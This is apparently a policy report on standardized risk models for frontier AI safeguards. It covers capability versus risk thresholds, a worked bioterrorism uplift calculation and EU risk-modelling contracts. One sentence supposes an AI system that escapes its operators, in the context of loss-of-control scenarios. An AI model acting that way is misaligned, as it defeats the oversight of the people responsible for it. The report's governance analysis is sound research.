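# Regulator-owned standardized risk models for frontier AI safeguards

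## What sets off safeguards, and what a risk model adds

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A system that helps chemists find new medicines may also help a terrorist find a new toxin, and one that repairs software may also help someone break into it. Developers therefore build safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, security against theft of the trained system, limits on who may use it and, in the extreme case, a halt to release or further development. The strongest safeguards are expensive and hinder honest users, so developers hold them back until some condition, called the trigger, makes them necessary.

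Most triggers now in use describe what an AI system can do. In their safety frameworks, developers commit to taking a certain step if a system reaches a certain capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "if-then commitments". A trigger can also be an amount of harm, such as a number of expected deaths a year. Tests can't measure that directly, so estimating it requires a risk model, a calculation that links a hazard, step by step, to the probability and size of real-world harm. A firm can choose what goes into the calculation and let a supervisor review it, which makes it an internal model. In a standardized risk model, a public body fixes the structure and parameters once for all developers.

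### One test result, two conclusions

In an invented example, two developers test their newest AI systems on the same questions about laboratory work with viruses, and each system gets 44% right. The first developer assumes that ten small groups of amateurs try to make and release a dangerous virus each year, that the system raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that one success kills 100,000 people. That comes to 2,000 extra expected deaths a year. The second developer assumes that a single team of trained scientists tries each year and would learn little from the system. The team's chance of success rises from 5% to 5.1%, and a success kills 10,000 people, which comes to 10 extra expected deaths a year. If both developers had promised to stay below 100 extra expected deaths a year, the first would have to withhold its system and the second could release. A reader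 could not tell from the test score alone which developer's assumptions are closer to the truth.

A test of this kind exists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* presents the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on what to do when a complex laboratory procedure goes wrong, which the biosecurity group SecureBio published in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. OpenAI's o3, then the best AI system on the test, reached 43.8%. (The record has moved since: SecureBio later tried a pre-release system that beat every other one it had tested.)

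After the researchers sent their results to the major AI companies, the companies responded differently, according to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. xAI published a framework pledging to add virology safeguards to future versions of its system. OpenAI said it had added new protections to the systems it had just released. Anthropic included the scores in its documentation but proposed no specific measures, and Google declined to comment. The companies had no common rule for what the results required them to do. This episode doesn't prove that they responded differently because they assumed different risks, since they also had different products and TIME did not report which attackers or what death toll each had in mind.

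### The terms

An evaluation, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, tests an AI system's abilities or tendencies under set conditions. Some evaluations put questions to the system alone. Others, known as human-uplift studies, give people a task with and without the system's help. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these studies typically compare the system's help with what an internet search would turn up.

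A capability threshold triggers safeguards when an AI system can do a specified thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used: the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A risk threshold triggers safeguards based on the probability and size of a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation rule that a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The paper's version for AI leaves the numbers blank: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

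A threat scenario is a defined combination of actor, target and route to harm. In one scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a group of attackers breaks into a small company through an internet-facing application and holds its data for ransom. The baseline risk is the risk in such a scenario without help from AI, like the 0.1% and the 5% in the invented case above. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies heavily on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review to estimate it. Baseline risk fits loss-of-control scenarios poorly, because an AI system that escapes its operators has no counterpart in a world without AI.

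Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, speed or reach that comes from using an AI system, such as a rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to count increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The uplift conversion is the official table or function that turns an evaluation result into uplift. A harm parameter is the official figure for the damage if a threat scenario succeeds, for example 100,000 deaths from one released virus.

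*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for the continual estimation of AI risk, combines these quantities by defining risk as the expected size of the harm from a system's behaviour over a set period. The formula is risk = Σ p(ω) × h(ω), where p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω, h(ω) is the harm it does, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The choice of period affects which harms are counted. Koessler and colleagues observe that twelve months would suit a company's business year but would leave out someone who needs several years to build a biological weapon. The definition also means that the same trained AI system carries a different risk when the conditions of its release change.

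### Easier to measure, or closer to what matters

This report takes its distinction between capability thresholds and risk thresholds from Koessler and colleagues, who compare both with a third kind of trigger, the compute threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train an AI system. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Developers can count operations early and easily, but the count is a very rough guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out systems that deserve a closer look. Capabilities take more work to establish but are a better guide. Risk is what people ultimately want to know, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate.

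Risk is hard to estimate partly because developers lack access to the necessary information. A developer can run evaluations itself before release, but to estimate risk it would also need to know how many people want to do harm, what they can already do, and how well hospitals, water companies or banks would cope. Intelligence agencies know some of this and developers know very little, but the agencies know less than developers about what AI systems can do and how people use them. There are too few past incidents to fill the gap, so estimators rely on calculation and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare disasters.

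Capability thresholds avoid most of this, but they have a weakness of their own. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that developers have been treating capability scores as the output of a risk model when they are an input. A system gets the same score whether ten people in the world would misuse it or ten thousand. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that such thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that determine how likely it is. As a result, thresholds can be too lax or too strict. Koessler and colleagues warn that they may be too strict because malicious actors may have no access to the system or society may have strengthened its defences.

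Risk can also be measured in a common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. This makes it possible to set the same risk limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to allocate safety spending accordingly. Capability thresholds for hacking and virology, by contrast, may unintentionally correspond to very different levels of risk.

Evaluations do not remove the need for judgement either. In 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the system had reached the weapons threshold. That decision prompted Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which examined the tests at eight companies. OpenAI acted on a similar doubt about its Astra system. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities,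 even after combining internal evaluations with expert assessments.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended using both kinds of threshold. They advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for daily decisions until risk estimates became more dependable.

### Four parts of a trigger

Any trigger, whether a capability threshold or a risk threshold, contains four things: a measurement of the AI system, a conversion from that measurement to uplift in some threat scenario (which involves an attacker and a baseline), a harm figure, and an acceptable level. A risk threshold has to state all four, while a capability threshold leaves the last three implicit in its wording, where whoever set the threshold decided them, knowingly or not.

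OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) illustrates all four parts in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which is unusually explicit. The measurement comes from OpenAI's capability evaluations. The conversion lies in the requirement that the system give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. The harm figure is a minimum for "severe harm" of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The acceptable level is the risk that remains when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. Of the last three parts, only the harm figure has a number. OpenAI takes advice from outside experts, but it set all four parts itself.

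Developers can measure added risk against different baselines, and the choice matters a great deal. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers also compare new systems with human performance, their own previous systems and competitors' systems. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers AI systems that anyone may download, treats the added risk as minimal if a release only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns against using existing systems as the baseline, because if each new system is acceptable so long as it is only slightly riskier than those already released, the total risk could grow exponentially even though each step looks small.

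The attackers that thresholds cover also change. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) many times. In March 2025, it added a threshold concerning help to moderately resourced state programmes, which are very different from a science graduate working alone. In May 2026, it rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Such revisions can change which AI systems cross a threshold even if the systems themselves stay the same.

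The acceptable level of risk varies most, even in industries with long experience. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. They regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set this level for AI. Aviation already works this way. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen.

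That leaves open who should set the other parts. Touzet and colleagues outline one possible division of work, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the modelling, and regulators compare the results with a preset limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks its signatories to model systemic risks. Under a regulator-owned design, the regulator would also set the conversion and the harm figure. A design without a risk model would leave both implicit in the wording of a capability threshold.

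| Who fixes it? | Regulator-owned standardized risk model | Developers' internal models under supervision | Capability thresholds without a risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Developer supplies it, in a form outsiders can check | Developer, subject to review | Developer or outside evaluator |
| Conversion to uplift | Public body, one version for all | Each developer, subject to review | Nobody separately; part of the threshold's wording |
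| Harm figure | Public body | Each developer, subject to review | Nobody separately; part of the threshold's wording |
| Acceptable level | Public body | Public body | Whoever writes the threshold, today usually the developer |
| What sets off the duty | Estimated harm above a limit | Estimated harm above a limit | A capability |

Nothing in the last column prevents a government from writing the thresholds itself.

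The regulator-owned design combines a risk threshold with a capability threshold. It compares expected harm with a limit, as a risk threshold does, but developers submit only measurements, as they would under a capability threshold, and the public body handles the rest of the calculation. Those measurements must be checkable inputs, meaning that an outsider can repeat, inspect or audit them within a stated tolerance. In the invented case, both companies would report 44%, take the figures for attackers, uplift and death toll from the same official source, and get the same number of expected deaths if they planned the same kind of release.

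How much the hybrid differs from an ordinary capability threshold depends on what else goes into the calculation. If the only input is one test score, and estimated risk always rises with that score, then a single score corresponds to the limit, and the public body could publish that score instead of the calculation. If the calculation also includes inputs such as the number of users and the strength of the filters, no single test score marks the limit. A system that scores 44% can then fall on either side of the limit, depending on how its developer releases it.

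## How a regulator-owned risk model would turn a test result into a duty

Under the regulator-owned design, the official calculation estimates the deaths or damage that an AI system would add each year. That estimate determines which safeguards the developer must put in place.

### The formula

For a single threat scenario, the calculation multiplies four quantities for each type of actor and adds up the products:

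expected yearly harm = Σᵢ Nᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ(c) × D

Nᵢ is the number of actors of type i, and aᵢ is the number of attempts each makes per year. sᵢ(c) is the chance that an attempt succeeds when the actor can use an AI system with measured capability c. D is the harm parameter. The added risk is the formula's result minus the baseline risk, which is calculated the same way but with actors' success rates without the system.

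For the ten amateur groups in the invented case, the formula gives 3,000 expected deaths a year with the AI system and 1,000 without it, so the added risk is 2,000 expected deaths a year.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the same four factors for misuse. It separates the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI can affect them differently. AI may draw in people who would never have tried, and it may let existing attackers work faster. The paper also splits the chance of success into steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a particular test, but experts who estimate them separately may each picture a different attack, so the combined estimate may not match any attack that someone would carry out.

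A complete risk model needs many scenarios. For cyberattacks alone, the same paper counts 560 possible combinations of actor, target and method, and models only some of them. Under a regulator-owned design, the public body would also choose which combinations to model.

| Part of the calculation | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Threat scenarios and types of actor | Public body |
| Number of actors (N) and attempt rate (a) | Public body |
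| Measured capability (c) | Developer, as a checkable input |
| Uplift conversion, from c to the chance of success (s) | Public body |
| Harm parameter (D) | Public body |
| Safeguards and conditions of release | Developer, as checkable inputs |
| Limits and the duties attached to them | Public body |

### A worked example: one attacker and an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through such a calculation for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, proposes no regulation, but his figures show what a public body would have to decide if it wrote one.

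The example supposes that future AI systems produce worrying results in two studies. In one, a randomised trial, 100 science graduates get three months, a basic laboratory and $100,000 to complete a difficult virology task. The control group may use the internet and AI systems about as capable as those of 2023. The other group may also use the best current systems, with their refusals switched off. The second group's success rate is ten percentage points higher, which means five more people succeed if the groups are equal in size.

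In the other study, graduates spend two weeks using AI to write an attack plan, and judges appointed by the US national security community grade it. The average grade has to reach 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams that had only the internet averaged 3.5 in an earlier study. The grade depends on who sits on the panel and what they think is feasible, unlike a plain score such as the share of questions a system gets right. An outsider could check that the judges followed their procedure, but a new panel might grade the same plans differently.

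Righetti divides potential attackers by education. His central estimates, with arrows where the AI systems change them, are:

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would then also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
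| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

An attack that gets this far has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and such an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. These numbers are uncertain, so Righetti gives each a range and runs a simulation that draws values from the ranges many thousands of times. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, then made their own estimates. The table shows the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

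| | Without the new AI systems | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly probability, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's figures imply that the AI systems add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, and the reviewers' medians imply 6,000. The reviewers' rough agreement with Righetti is weaker support for his estimate than it seems, because they had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, and some of their ranges did not overlap with each other.

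Much of the increase comes from assumptions that neither study tests. The trial measured only science graduates, whose laboratory success rate rose from 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that the same AI systems would double the success rate of people with doctorates, help everyone else, and make graduates and others twice as likely to try, because people are more willing to attempt something that might work. Multiplying the central estimates by hand gives about 24,000 added deaths (the next part explains why this is more than 12,000). The change the trial measured accounts for only about 8,000 of them.

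The panel's grade, by contrast, changes none of the numbers. Better planning should raise the rate at which attackers succeed outside the laboratory. But graduates who can do the laboratory work only with AI are less able than the exceptional ones who could do it without, which should lower that rate. Righetti assumes that the two effects roughly cancel and leaves the rate unchanged. In an official version, the regulator would have to specify what happens when a system passes the trial but fails the panel.

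The formula above is too simple because it lets only the chance of success vary with capability. As this example shows, the attempt rate varies too, and the two effects multiply. In Righetti's simulations, total deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rise, the total exceeds 100,000. The harm parameter can also change. In another scenario, AI also helps to discover dangerous viruses, and Righetti raises the deaths per epidemic to 10 million, which brings the yearly figure to 52,000.

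### Which number counts as the answer

Anyone can multiply the central estimates and compare the results with the simulation. For science graduates with AI help, 20 million × 11% × 26% gives 572,000 people who could carry out an attack. At a yearly rate of 0.06 attacks per million such people, that is 0.034 attacks a year. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.057. If each attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 1.1%, close to the simulated 1.0%. Multiplying by 2.5 million deaths gives about 28,000 deaths a year, twice the simulated 14,000. For the baseline, the same method gives about 4,000 deaths a year, compared with 2,000 in the simulation.

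Most of the gap arises because the inputs and the result are different kinds of average. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and he assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. With that range, the distribution has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. His 2.5 million is therefore close to the mean, but the 14,000 is a median, so half of the simulated results were higher.

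A rule that refers only to "expected deaths" would leave the figure open to dispute by a factor of five or more. The median is 14,000, a rough lognormal fit to the published range puts the mean somewhere between 60,000 and 80,000, and the 95th percentile is 305,000. The rule must therefore specify which statistic to use. It must also specify how to subtract the baseline, because the difference between two medians (here 14,000 minus 2,000) need not equal the median of the differences.

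The mean fits the term "expected deaths" better than the median does, and means from separate scenarios add up to the mean of the total, which medians generally do not. But the mean depends heavily on the rarest disasters. When Righetti compared sources on the size of epidemics, most of their averages lay between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cut this range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A regulator that chose the mean would have to defend its assumptions about events that almost nobody has data on. Using the median would largely avoid this, but only by giving the worst outcomes little weight.

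Labels need the same care as statistics. Righetti's summary table labels the row with 67% for doctorates as the share of attackers who "would still be caught or stopped". But his parameter section uses the row as the share who succeed, and gives people with doctorates the higher rate because their activities look more legitimate. Someone who took the label literally would get nearly the same baseline, about 4,400 deaths instead of 4,000, but the figure with AI help would be 67,000 instead of 28,000.

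The rate is also unsettled. For science graduates, it is 50% in the text, 26% in the parameter table and 33% in the summary table. Calculated by hand, these rates give about 44,000, 24,000 and 30,000 added deaths. Such errors matter little in a research report compared with the uncertainty, but in an official table they could decide whether a company may release its product.

### From deaths to duties

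Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody has published a single authoritative set of thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. The limits and duties below are invented.

| Added expected deaths a year (invented) | Duty (invented) |
|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Report the test results |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Install filters that outsiders have tested, and strengthen security against theft |
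| Above 10,000 | Withhold the system until safeguards bring the figure below 10,000 |

If the rule subtracts medians, the added risk in Righetti's example is 12,000 and the developer may not release. If the public body then revises its view of attackers and halves every attempt rate, the result changes even though the trial result, the panel's grade and the AI system stay the same. The formula multiplies by the attempt rate, so the baseline falls to 1,000, the figure with AI help to 7,000, and the added risk to 6,000. The developer may now release with filters and better security.

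The attempt rate is so uncertain that halving it would be a modest revision. Righetti's reading of past cases suggests about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while a comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggests 0.1. He settles on 0.03. If all attempt rates moved in proportion, the lower figure would mean 4,000 added deaths and the higher one 40,000. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight US incidents with the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that the true rate is above ten a year. He thinks government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range, which developers cannot do.

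The reviewers' medians would also put the developer in the middle tier, at 6,000. The six subject experts alone had medians of 5,000 deaths without the AI systems and 7,000 with them, an increase of only 2,000. So even when everyone accepts the measurement, the duty depends heavily on whose judgements go into the official table and how the public body combines them.

The calculation would also include safeguards. Righetti's figures assume none, and he expects that targeted ones could reduce the risk substantially. If the official table credited a filter with removing 80% of the added risk (another invented number), the figure would fall from 12,000 to 2,400, and the developer could move down a tier by proving that its filter works. Evidence about the filter would then matter as much as the trial, and an outsider would need to be able to check both.

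### What the formula leaves open

A public body could adopt this formula and still end up with very different rules, depending on four further choices.

The regulator has to decide whether to publish the model's parameters. Righetti published nearly all of his, with an online calculator that lets readers change them, but withheld some of the reasoning about which releases would become epidemics because it could help an attacker. Publishing the figures lets developers work out their duties early and lets outside experts find mistakes like the reversed label. It also shows developers what result they need to stay under the limit. If added deaths rose in proportion to the trial result, a gain of just over eight percentage points would reach the 10,000 limit, and a developer would have good reason to look for a test set-up that gave eight. Keeping the figures secret makes this harder, but a company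 could then pay to build a system before learning that it may not release it.

The official figures will not fit every developer's situation. A company that offers its system only to a few hundred vetted laboratories could fairly object to a calculation that assumes 20 million science graduates can use it. The rule could let the company substitute its own number if it has good evidence, or it could allow no substitutions. Allowing them makes individual results more accurate, but companies will mostly challenge numbers that are too high for them and not those that are too low, which would pull the estimates down over time.

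The regulator could also treat the official result as either the only measure of risk or a floor. If it were the only measure, a developer with a score of 900 deaths would avoid the stricter duties even if its own staff had found a route to harm that the official scenarios omit. With a floor, the higher of the official figure and the figure from the developer's internal model would count. Bank regulators have used floors of this kind. A floor would require supervisors to review every internal model, though, which is much of the work that a standardized risk model was supposed to save.

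The last choice is whether to count risk per developer or across all of them. Righetti's trial gives participants the best AI systems available from any developer, so his figure of 12,000 deaths covers the whole field. Suppose instead that one company's system causes the entire increase. If a rival releases an equally capable system a month later, it adds almost no risk, because attackers already have what they need. A rule that counts only the risk each new system adds would therefore allow the rival's release without safeguards. Similarly, ten developers whose systems each add 900 deaths in separate scenarios would all stay below the 1,000 limit, though together they add 9,000. A limit on total risk would address both cases, but it would make each developer's duties depend on what its competitors have released, and the public body would need a way to divide the permitted risk among them.

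## The case for a public body fixing the model

No author or public body appears to have proposed the regulator-owned design in full, though many people have argued for parts of it. The closest proposal is *A Call for Better Risk Modelling* (Jan and Charbel, 2025). The EU's code of practice calls for "state-of-the-art" risk modelling from developers but doesn't define the term. Jan and Charbel argue that if scientists could agree on the best risk models, the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose AI, "could force companies to apply these". Every developer would then work with the same model structure. But Jan and Charbel don't propose that the AI Office fix the numbers or that developers hand over only measurements.

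### Same score, same duty

In the invented case of two developers with the same 44% score, the more pessimistic one would lose sales to the other even if both were honest. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that companies may avoid proper risk management if it makes them less competitive. It adds that this pressure is likely to be worst for the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk. If every developer had to use the same official assumptions, none would lose customers by being more cautious about attackers than its rivals.

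A developer would also lose the chance to pick assumptions that suit it. These choices matter a lot because the formula multiplies its inputs. Suppose a developer lowers the number of actors, the attempt rate, the chance of success and the death toll by a third each. It could defend any one of these changes, since Righetti's evidence on the attempt rate alone spans a factor of ten. Together they would cut the estimate by 80%, as much as the invented filter described earlier, and likewise move the developer down a tier. This could happen without anyone lying, if staff found the more reassuring evidence slightly more convincing at each step.

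The post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* similarly criticizes companies' current qualitative thresholds as easy to revise internally when they become inconvenient.

### What an auditor can check

Anyone who audits a developer's internal model has to judge whether a number such as a 0.3% chance of success is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this is difficult. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. If an auditor suspects that a developer's figure is too low, neither of them has much evidence to settle the question. An auditor can much more easily check a claim that a system answered 44% of test questions correctly, by running the test again.

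Nobody could validate an official risk model, or a developer's own, against past catastrophes. The advantage of an official model is that experts would argue about each number once, in one place. If five developers each modelled six scenarios with four uncertain numbers per scenario, supervisors would have 120 numbers to argue about. An official model of six such scenarios would have 24, although a mistake in any of them would affect all five developers.

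### Who decides how much harm counts

Like Koessler and colleagues, Caputo and colleagues want governments rather than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and add that the public should deliberate on it.

The harm figure involves a similar choice. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Treated as exchange rates, California's thresholds imply about $20 million per death and OpenAI's very roughly $100 million. Neither the legislature nor the company meant them that way, but a risk model that combines deaths and damage in one figure needs an exchange rate, and experiments can't determine what it should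 be.

But this argument covers only part of the calculation. How many people a released virus would kill and how much an AI system helps an attacker are empirical questions, for epidemiologists and experimenters respectively. A government could set the value of harm and the acceptable level of risk and still let developers estimate the rest. The case for taking the uplift conversion away from developers has to rest on their incentives and the difficulty of auditing them.

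### What only a government can see

Caputo and colleagues observe that most discussion of risk management is about one company at a time, while "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively". No company can calculate that total risk, and a government could not calculate it by adding up the results of companies' internal models, because one developer may report a mean and another a median, and both may be counting the same attackers.

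Even if developers use consistent statistics, adding up their estimates can give the wrong total. Suppose a group of attackers would cause 800 expected deaths a year without AI, and each of two AI systems alone would double this. Each developer reports 800 added deaths, for a sum of 1,600. If both systems help with the same step in the same way, an attacker gains nothing from using the second, and the true total is 800. If one helps with growing the virus and the other with releasing it, an attacker who uses both causes four times as many deaths as without AI, and the true total is 2,400. To tell these cases apart, someone has to test both systems on the same scenarios. A common reporting format would help, but it would not be enough if each developer still chose its own scenarios.

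Companies also react to each other. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes its researchers' concerns about approaches that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a new system.

Caputo and colleagues, like Righetti, think governments may be better placed than AI companies to estimate the threat from malicious groups. An intelligence agency could contribute to an official figure without telling five companies how it got its information.

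The drawbacks of secrecy are already visible in the United States. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their systems for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But she argues that developers should be able to predict which systems the government will review, and that they can't challenge a decision they don't understand. She points to export controls, where the government published the encryption strengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

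An official risk model could work the same way, with a published attempt rate based on secret evidence. Developers could then calculate their duties, but outside experts would be unable to check the rate. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe instead leaned towards sharing general findings widely and reserving sensitive details, including parameters, for trusted technical bodies.

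### Who should build the official risk model

The workshop did not endorse a single official risk model. Some participants thought that developers should produce at least the baseline risk models and that outside evaluators should then validate, challenge or extend them with independent information, an arrangement closer to supervised internal models. Participants also increasingly agreed that the field will need several risk models. Results deserve more confidence when models built on different assumptions produce similar ones, and any differences show which assumptions matter most.

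A public body could accept the second point and still own the result. It could commission several risk models from independent teams, combine them with published weights, and issue one conversion table. Developers with the same score and release plans would still have the same duties. The paper offers some support for keeping that table simple, since Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds fixed in advance to need simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does.

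Participants saw some appeal in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from many independently developed models. But they noted that it works by consensus, which lets governments press for lower estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. A similar body for AI would face developers with strong commercial reasons to play down risk.

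Under an official risk model, developers could no longer choose their own numbers, but they would have a strong reason to lobby over the numbers that apply to everyone. Industry influence has already caused a similar dispute in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports on an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting of the code of practice. The Commission maintained that all participants had equal opportunities to engage.

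### What the EU has commissioned

The nearest thing in practice is a set of contracts that the AI Office put out to tender in 2025, worth €9,080,000 in total according to the Future of Life Institute. The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five deal with risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software and infrastructure to test AI systems that act on their own.

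Contractors on the five risk lots have broadly the same tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds. They develop new evaluations that are private to the Commission, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the AI Office on new developments and, when it asks, run more complex tests such as uplift studies.

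A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI announced on 2 February that the project will last three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The other main members are SecureBio and SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, and the subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio (2026) plans to build its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and to calibrate AI results against human experts' results. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs until the end of 2028.

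| Part of the regulator-owned design | What the Commission is buying | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Scenarios from workshops with the AI Office | A duty on developers to use them |
| Uplift conversion and harm figures | A risk model for each area | Official values that bind developers |
| Acceptable level | Thresholds to inform further evaluation work | Safeguards that developers must adopt when they cross one |
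| Measurement | Private tests, existing public tests and a reporting template | A rule that turns the results into duties |

Neither the notice nor the winners' announcements make these risk models binding or fix the parameters developers must use. Eight months after its announcement, the CBRN consortium does not seem to have published a risk model, a scenario or a threshold. The work could still affect developers indirectly. The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict a system's availability, and its officials would probably consult the risk models it paid for when deciding whether to do so.

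Private evaluations are also an imperfect fit for the regulator-owned design. Developers can't train their systems on questions they have never seen, which makes the scores more trustworthy. But if only the Commission and its contractors can run a test, neither a developer that disputes its score nor an independent researcher can repeat the measurement.

### Can a regulator buy the expertise?

One objection is that regulators don't know enough to build such a risk model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, has said that a lack of money and talent will be one of the main obstacles to enforcing it. He was speaking mainly of national governments, which lose technical staff to better-paying technology companies.

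The tender suggests one reply, that a regulator can hire specialists by contract. Other governments do this too. SecureBio already had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when it joined the European consortium. The UK's science and technology department awarded SaferAI about £63,500 to review how the country's AI Security Institute assesses risk (DSIT, 2025). The European regulator also has some expertise of its own. Researchers from the AI Office and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have co-written a paper on how to balance the insight from evaluations against their burden.

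The sums are small. If the six European lots were equal and each lasted three years, the tender would pay about €500,000 per lot per year. That might fund a few good scenarios, but the cyber risk model described earlier began with 560 possible combinations of actor, target and method.

More money would not quickly produce more specialists. DSIT received one bid for its review and awarded the contract without a call for competition, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons". The contract went to SaferAI, which is also helping to build the Commission's CBRN risk model. Its staff co-wrote *Risk Tiers* and the workshop paper, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Governments hire SaferAI because of this respectable record, but the record also means that a regulator might struggle to find a reviewer for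 its official risk model that had no part in the work behind it.

Contractors may also have ties to developers. Workshop participants wanted a strict separation, in which no organisation provides services to a developer and later audits it. FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* mentions that FAR.AI red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5, meaning it tried to get past the system's safeguards. Whether such work creates a conflict depends on who commissioned it and on what terms, so a regulator would need to ask every bidder about both.

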